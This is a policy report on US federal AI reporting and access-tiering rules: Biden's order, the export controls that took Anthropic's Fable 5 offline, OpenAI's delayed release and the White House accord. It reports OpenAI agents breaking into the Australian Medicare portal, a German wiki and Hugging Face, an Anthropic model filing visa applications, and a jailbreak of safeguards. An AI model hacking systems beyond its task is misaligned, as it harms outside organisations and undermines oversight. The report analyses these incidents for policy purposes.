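# Why US federal law does not require AI developers to report on their models or to tier access to them

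## What would a reporting or access-tiering law require?

No US federal statute requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to report on them to the government or to restrict dangerous capabilities to approved users. These models now come mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Laws and bills define them by the computing power used to train them, the developer's revenue, or what they can do in tests. The European Union, California and New York have passed reporting rules, but similar federal bills have stalled in Congress. Since June 2026, the Trump administration has influenced some releases through export rules and a framework that it calls voluntary.

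Mandatory reporting and access tiering are recurring proposals in the American debate. Mandatory reporting would legally require developers to tell the government about a model's training, test results, dangerous capabilities or safety incidents. Access tiering would give users different levels of access to a model's capabilities, depending on who they are and what they have proved about themselves. A reporting requirement alone would let developers sell any model to anyone as long as they informed the government, while tiering would limit which capabilities they could offer to whom. Licensing would go further than either by requiring government approval before a developer could release a model.

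### What a developer would report, and when

A duty to report can begin before a model exists. Under a notice rule, a developer tells a federal department that it is training, or is about to train, a model above a set size, usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since repealed, worked partly this way. Such a notice is easy to write because a company knows how much computing it is using, but officials learn almost nothing from it about what the model will be able to do.

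Developers already test their models for hacking skill or knowledge of pathogens, and many publish a summary of the results, known as a system card, at release. A law could require them to send the full results to a government body before release. California's 2025 statute on frontier models, SB 53, requires less. Developers must publish a summary of a new model's features and risks before they deploy it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). A public summary has to leave out anything that would help an attacker, which is one reason to want a confidential channel as well.

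A rule on dangerous capabilities is narrower. It applies only once a test shows that the model can do something the rule lists, such as break into a well-defended network unaided. The developer must then tell the government promptly, whether or not a release is near.

Rules that take effect at release don't cover companies' earlier internal use of their newest models, some of which are never sold. According to the California Legislature's analysis, SB 53 separately requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The office keeps a confidential channel for these summaries.

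Incident reporting covers harmful or unauthorised behaviour that has already happened, and the deadline matters most. California allows 15 days from discovery and New York 72 hours. Fortune (2026) reports that in the European Union, developers of models that pose systemic risk have 15 days to report a serious incident to the AI Office, which supervises such models, and two days to report the most serious ones. The report can be short. California's statute, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

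Much of the difficulty in a reporting law lies in defining which events qualify. In California, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the statute (2025). An agent (a model that acts on its own through a browser or other software) can therefore break into many computers without triggering that part of the law. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, and company officials knew and kept quiet. OpenAI later said the activity was not a security incident, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The European Commission has since confirmed that it received an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. No American law required OpenAI to disclose the episode, Fortune noted.

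### A worked example: the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in eastern Australia), OpenAI was running an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website for figures from the national health insurance system. It found a way to run commands on the website's server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

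Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament in November. OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company had started that review after its agents hacked Hugging Face, an American technology firm. At 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) also places the breach in June, its discovery in August and the email on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from the breach.

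Of those 84 days, 55 passed before OpenAI documented the breach and 29 after. The table shows when two common deadlines would fall, assuming OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August. OpenAI may have known a little earlier, in which case each deadline would be earlier by the same amount.

| Rule | Latest date for the notice | Gain on what happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal deadline (what happened) | 10 September | – | 84 |
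| 15 days from discovery | 27 August | 14 days | 70 |
| 72 hours from discovery | 15 August | 26 days | 58 |

The stricter deadline would have helped. Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, five days after the email, and at the same pace a notice on 15 August would have taken it offline around 20 August. But 58 of the 84 days would remain, because a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't make companies discover breaches sooner. It might even give them a reason not to look. If the 72 hours ran from the breach itself, the deadline would have been 21 June, when OpenAI had nothing to report.

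Monitoring shortens the first 55 days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his claim that this had let OpenAI alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Searching old records is slower and more expensive. OpenAI put the cost of its wider review at more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without the company's email. To provide early warning, a reporting law therefore has to require developers to keep logs and check them, which is more demanding than filling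 in a form.

The case also raises some smaller drafting problems. Kwon said OpenAI delayed after August because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. A statute whose clock starts when a company "determines" that an incident has occurred would allow the same delay, so a drafter would want to require a partial notice with details to follow. Where the notice is sent also matters. Services Australia's staff opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, in a daily sweep of the inbox, and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach only on 19 September. A law with an injury threshold like California's would probably not have covered the case, since nobody was hurt.

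OpenAI published its own reporting rules on 16 September, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Incidents that affect outsiders fall into this category, so the voluntary scheme sets no deadline for a case like Medicare. OpenAI apologised to Australians on 28 September, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Kwon told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting.

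### Tiers of access

The mildest form of tiering is an identity check, in which the developer asks for proof of a user's name, employer or purpose before unlocking a capability. Early access goes further by giving trusted partners time to repair their own systems before attackers have the same tool. A trusted partner is an organisation allowed to use a restricted model before the public or instead of it. A developer can also release one model under two sets of safeguards. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a guide on the personal site mythos.one, describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 this way. The public version declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or hands them to another model, and the restricted version relaxes those limits for vetted defenders and researchers.

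A law can also use nationality to decide who gets access. Export controls require a licence before a technology goes to a foreign country or a foreign national, including one who works in the United States. The public lost all access to two Anthropic models when the Commerce Department applied such controls to them on 12 June 2026, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique by the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group.

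The best-known access tier began as a company's own decision. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted that day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*. The company argued that the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the industry needed time to prepare. It instead gave access to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and reports that the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. A third-party summary of the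 system card, also titled *Project Glasswing*, adds that automated monitors check the partners' use for signs of misuse but do not block it. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

No statute required any of this. In April, Anthropic needed nobody's approval for its list, an excluded firm had no right of appeal, and the company could have widened or dropped the tier at any time. A rival with an equally capable model could have sold it to anyone. A tiering law would have to settle what Anthropic decided alone: which test result puts a model in the restricted class, who vets the users and by what standard, what recourse a refused applicant has, and what penalty a developer faces for ignoring the rule. It would also have to address open models, because a developer can enforce tiers only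 while it controls the servers on which the model runs. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy.

### What each kind of federal action can compel

Washington can act on reporting or tiering through instruments of very different strength.

| Instrument | Who makes it | What it can compel | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
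| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Private conduct, within constitutional limits, with penalties | A new statute, or a court ruling against it |
| Agency regulation | A department or commission, usually after public comment | Private conduct, within powers that a statute gives the agency | A new rulemaking, an act of Congress or a court ruling |
| Executive order | The president alone | The work of federal agencies; companies only through powers that existing law supplies | The signature of the same president or a successor, an act of Congress or a court ruling |
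| Voluntary agreement | An agency and a company | Only what the company accepts | Usually, either side withdraws |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is at the bottom of this table because it tests models by agreement with their developers. But an instrument's formal rank is a poor guide to how much pressure it puts on developers. The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary early access for the government and disclaimed any licensing requirement, yet A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* warned that developers might in practice find it hard to stay out. That kind of pressure depends on the administration in office. A company can resist it, or a new president can drop it, without a vote in Congress.

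A statute is harder to get. A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, which goes to a committee whose chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. Most bills get no further. Both chambers pass bills by simple majority, but the Senate normally needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate, so 41 can block a bill. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so a reporting law needs votes from both. A special budget procedure avoids the 60-vote requirement, but it covers taxes and spending and is unlikely to cover a duty to report incidents. Sponsors of a stuck bill often try to attach it to one that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill.

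Both chambers must then approve the same text. If the president vetoes it, a two-thirds vote in each chamber can override the veto. A bill that has not completed this process when a two-year Congress ends must be reintroduced and start over. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

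## What happened to the Biden administration's rules?

For almost a year, developers of the largest AI models had to report to the federal government. President Biden ordered the reporting in October 2023, without a vote in Congress, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Biden administration also proposed regulations on quarterly reports and on the foreign customers of cloud companies, but finished neither. In its last week, the administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation that limited where companies could send advanced chips and the most capable closed models. Trump's Commerce Department dropped that rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

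### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to begin requiring information from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters and abilities that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating the discovery and use of software flaws, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

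Until Commerce set its own criteria, the order used computing power as a stand-in for these abilities. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report their location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had fast links between them, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or five weeks at a third of full speed.

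Developers had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how they protected both from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The order listed tests on biological weapons, software attacks, influence over events and self-replication. But section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to delay a release, even if the test results were alarming.

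The order based its testing and reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prepare industry for military needs. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, criticised the use of a Cold War defence law for an order that, it argued, was driven by worries about discrimination, lost jobs and other harms to society.

Commerce explained its reading of the Defense Production Act in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether industry can support national defence. Commerce argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and security software were already using AI, so the government needed to know who was building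 the models and whether those models were reliable and secure. It also wanted the results of tests on weapons and hacking, so that it could prepare defence suppliers for enemies with the same tools.

This argument is reasonable for a survey, since the Act's wording on information is broad and Commerce had already used it to survey other industries. It is weaker for a permanent duty to report whether a model can copy itself, which has much less to do with defence production. A power to collect information also could not have been used to require tiered access. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

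### Quarterly reports and cloud customers

Commerce sent its first mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed replacing the survey with regular reports. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), companies would email BIS every quarter if they had any training run or cluster above the thresholds under way or planned within six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The proposal dropped the condition that a cluster's machines share a data centre, so a company couldn't have avoided the rule by spreading them over several sites.

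BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models, so the rule was mainly for future ones.

The proposed BIS rule would have done little for incidents like the Medicare breach. BIS could ask for "other information" on safety, but the proposal set no separate deadline for reporting harm. After OpenAI documented the breach, its next quarterly email would have been due on 15 October 2026, five weeks after the company wrote to the Australian agency. That email only had to cover training runs and clusters, so the breach would have come up later, if BIS asked about it.

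The industry's main complaint was the paperwork. BIS expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) called this a vast underestimate. CCIA said it supported the effort to make sure the models were safe and reliable, but it wanted the rule changed to require reports only once or twice a year, allow 60 days to answer questions, provide a safer channel than email, and explicitly exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests. Even at ten times BIS's estimate, the work would have occupied fewer than two full-time employees at each company, which is little for firms that can afford to train such models. The request for a safer channel is harder to dismiss, because the answers would have described how companies guarded their most valuable files.

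Others thought the proposal too weak. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked for fuller reporting of red-team results and safety practices, a confidential channel for employees, and a registry of large collections of chips. The AGORA database of AI policy lists the proposal as not finalised (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024).

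A separate part of section 4.2 dealt with foreign developers who rent American computers. It directed Commerce to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information, check their customers' identities, and record their names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses. Commerce published its proposal in January 2024 but never finalised it.

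These checks relied on emergency economic powers, and Biden notified Congress of them in a message printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump had ordered rules for identifying foreign cloud customers, and Biden's order built on that one.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule came closer to access tiering than anything else in federal regulation. The Commerce Department issued it on 13 January 2025 as an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is collecting comments. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a copy of the official notice.

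The rule sorted countries into three groups: 18 allies, about 120 countries with caps on chips, and adversaries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The chip limits in the table come mainly from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the conditions on weights come from the regulation's text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

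| Country group | Advanced chips | Weights of the most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 18 allies, including the UK, Japan and France | No cap | Companies based there could receive them without a licence |
| About 120 other countries | 50,000 per country, or 100,000 if the government signed an agreement with Washington; more for vetted companies | Licence needed, unless a company based in an allied country kept them in a secure facility |
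| Adversaries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | No access | No exemption from the licence requirement |

The control on weights was the first of its kind, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. It covered closed models above a computing threshold that Commerce could adjust, and it exempted any model whose developer published the weights. Its security conditions required a data-centre operator to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used, to limit how fast data could leave through each connection so that nobody could gradually copy the model out, and to vet the staff who could enter the building alone.

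These restrictions applied to holding a model, not to using one. The conditions for approved data-centre operators explicitly allowed them to sell access to models over the internet, and would have restricted such sales only if the US government placed the same limits on computers in the United States. A customer in Brazil could therefore still have used an American model's full hacking ability through a website, if the developer offered it. In 2026, Anthropic instead restricted who could use Mythos Preview, and kept the weights itself.

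The rule's opponents worried mostly about chips. Oracle, which rents out computing power, argued before publication that the caps would hand foreign markets to Chinese competitors. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said on the day of release that the rule would weaken American competitiveness. According to the news site TechRound, chip designers and cloud companies then lobbied for months, warning that buyers held up by American red tape would turn to Chinese suppliers.

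The White House had tried to answer this complaint in advance. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and didn't count towards a country's cap, and the White House said the overwhelming majority of orders were that small. A vetted company outside the allied group could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. But Nvidia and Oracle also wanted the very large orders, and the caps and vetting were an obstacle to those. It is impossible to check how many sales the rule would have prevented, because the caps never applied.

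The control on weights hardly affected chipmakers' business, so lost chip sales are a poor argument against it. But it was in the same regulation as the caps, and the campaign against the caps brought down both.

### What ended and what survived

In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's AI order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump revoked it within hours of taking office, ending its instruction to collect reports. His order, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", also revoked dozens of other Biden measures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It lists the AI order as item 2(ggg), according to the citation in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

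The Diffusion Rule was harder to remove, because it was already a regulation in force. On 13 May 2025, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule, which would have stifled American innovation according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, reported that BIS also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. But the announcement only began the process, as Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) noted, and Commerce still had to publish a formal notice. In the meantime, the head of BIS told his staff not to enforce the rule.

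Companies were left with a published regulation that nobody enforced. "Either fix it or don't," a former Commerce official, Felice Laird, said at an advisory meeting in June, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). She would have advised clients to comply with the published rules. The administration sent a draft replacement to other agencies for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions. The original rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations when the law firm Miller & Chevalier wrote its *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*.

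Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, challenged this way of ending a rule. In November 2025 she asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule. Agencies have to submit new rules to Congress, which can vote to reject them. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the GAO found there was nothing to submit for the planned rescission because it was not yet final, but that the instruction not to enforce was a rule. Commerce had not sent the instruction to Congress or indicated whether it would.

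| Measure | How far it got | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | In force from 30 October 2023 | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| Rule on cloud customers | Proposed in January 2024 | Never finalised |
| Rule on quarterly reports | Proposed in September 2024 | Never finalised |
| AI Diffusion Rule | In force from 13 January 2025, with compliance due on 15 May | Unenforced since May 2025; no formal rescission by mid-2026 |

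Older chip controls remain in force. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that advanced chips still need a licence, wherever they are going, if the buyer has its headquarters or parent company in China, Macau or certain other countries. That requirement dates from November 2023, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. Commerce also kept its AI testing institute, now called CAISI. The 2018 statute behind the Diffusion Rule is still in force, and it lets Commerce impose new export controls without going back to Congress, as the department did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

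All the measures that depended on the Trump administration's willingness to continue them disappeared. Trump revoked the executive order with one signature. The proposed rules had never become law, and a press release was enough to stop enforcement of the Diffusion Rule, even though formally repealing it would have required a new rulemaking. A president can also leave a statute unenforced, as Trump did when he repeatedly delayed enforcement of the 2024 law on the sale of TikTok. But he couldn't have repealed that law by himself, and a later president could have enforced it without a new law.

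The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's. The newer order is no more secure against being revoked.

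## How does the government restrict access to models without a statute?

In June 2026, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take two models offline and persuaded OpenAI to delay the public release of another, although Congress had passed no new law on AI models. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, under a 2018 statute, while officials only asked OpenAI to delay. The administration has since added a secret framework for reviewing new models, a safety accord with six companies, and a task force that seeks reports of incidents. Most of this has no legal force, but since June companies can't be sure what the government will do if they refuse to cooperate.

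### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after cancelling a first signing on 21 May. The earlier draft reportedly asked developers to share models with the government up to 90 days before release, and the signed version cut this to 30 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting White House officials and other agencies. The decision depends only on hacking ability,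 so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order. Biden's order had covered both abilities.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Because the threshold for coverage is classified, the framework lets a developer ask whether a model still in development will be covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that will get it early. Those 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) pointed out. If the partners then had access for a month before the public release, officials would have seen the model up to two months before the public.

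Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export law. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer could not sue over a breach of section 3(c).

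Critics disagreed about whether the order did too much or too little. On 8 June, Heath (2026) objected in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. The Congressional Research Service later warned that there would be gaps if major developers declined to take part, or if the review was too short to find the risks. The order did not specify what would happen to a company that stayed out, and its critics could not say either.

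### The Fable 5 shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use, with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

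At 5.21pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department. The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that a specific export now needs a licence. It covered both models and every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The letter became public four days later, when Bloomberg published it, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

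In principle, Americans could have kept using both models. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched the models off for everyone.

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials feared that attackers could use the method to gain access to the model's hacking skills. According to the Atlantic Council, Politico quoted an unnamed senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort" and said the administration had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which cites that remark, argues that the government wanted to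 stop the release for Americans too and knew that an order about foreigners would have that effect. The remark fits this reading, since weak government systems are as vulnerable to American attackers as to foreign ones.

Anthropic disputed the danger. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every company would essentially halt new frontier model releases.

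More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told the Wall Street Journal that the information Amazon had obtained was far more valuable to defenders than to attackers. This is a good objection to shutting down a model over one narrow jailbreak, because finding flaws to fix them is routine security work. It is a weaker answer to the worry that someone would soon find a worse one. Anthropic itself thought people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. The government published no technical findings, so outsiders can't tell whether it knew of anything more serious.

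### How access came back

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, it exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. For a few days, Fable 5 remained unavailable to anyone outside Anthropic, although it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5.

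Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the decision as an exchange for security commitments. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations. Bove (2026) reports in Fortune that Lutnick said publicly that the two weeks of talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

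These conditions resemble a law requiring reporting and tiered access, but they applied only to Anthropic, and no published rule set out what Commerce would ask of other developers. In April, Anthropic itself had chosen who could use Mythos Preview. By July, it had promised to report malicious activity to the government and needed approval for the organisations that could use Mythos 5. Anthropic kept the same two tiers when it released version 5.1 of both models in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

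The administration and Anthropic were already in court over a March decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation the Pentagon usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials acted out of concern for safety or dislike of the company. The quick settlement suggests that retaliation was not the only motive, as does officials' request that OpenAI also hold back a model that month. Still, an administration that wanted to punish a company could have used the same letter, and the secrecy would have made the motive hard to prove.

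### Whether export law reaches this far

Commerce cited two grounds in the letter of 12 June. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

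Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, found several weaknesses in this reasoning. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also long held that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or code is transferred, and its three advisory opinions saying so, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, were still on its website. Even Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had not restricted remote use. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote use, and Mayer Brown took that as a sign that the department didn't already have that power.

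The rule on military intelligence also fits the letter poorly. It concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to all foreigners, so a user in Canada needed a licence as much as one in Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government factual grounds to fear foreign intelligence services, but said a worldwide requirement on this basis was unprecedented.

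Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The firm argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic itself had complied and negotiated. A company that loses its main product overnight has good reason to do the same, because even a successful lawsuit could take longer than a settlement.

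### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. Instead, it launched a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" when he announced it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, as the Center for American Progress recounts.

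OpenAI waited at the government's request, without an export order forcing it to. The request came two weeks after the shutdown of Fable 5, and the Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, though OpenAI also had other reasons to stay on good terms with the government, including a contract for classified military work. In its announcement, quoted on Mondaq, OpenAI called the preview a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

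That process was due on 1 August. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but decided not to publish it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wrote that the government had spent the previous eight weeks reviewing models without published criteria or set timelines. She accepted that a security review before release was reasonable in principle, but thought the secrecy was unnecessary. Public export rules have long specified the key length at which an encryption product needs a licence, while the government's testing methods stayed classified. If the government published a similar threshold for hacking ability, developers would know whether to expect a review, and the tests could stay secret.

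The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who had been able to read it, or whether a participating developer could still share its model with a foreign government. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress critique, so the two articles are not independent judgements.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

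After disclosures over the summer that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, the administration turned to AI companies' internal controls. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. None of the four layers involves a report to the government. The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding",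 creates no regulatory requirements, though it says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group's leaders warned AI companies that month that "delayed notification" of incidents would "not be tolerated". The group's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

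The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, ending on 12 February 2027. Michael's task is to develop ways for companies to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The White House said the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. So when the government told companies not to report late, it had not yet decided what they should report, to whom, or how soon.

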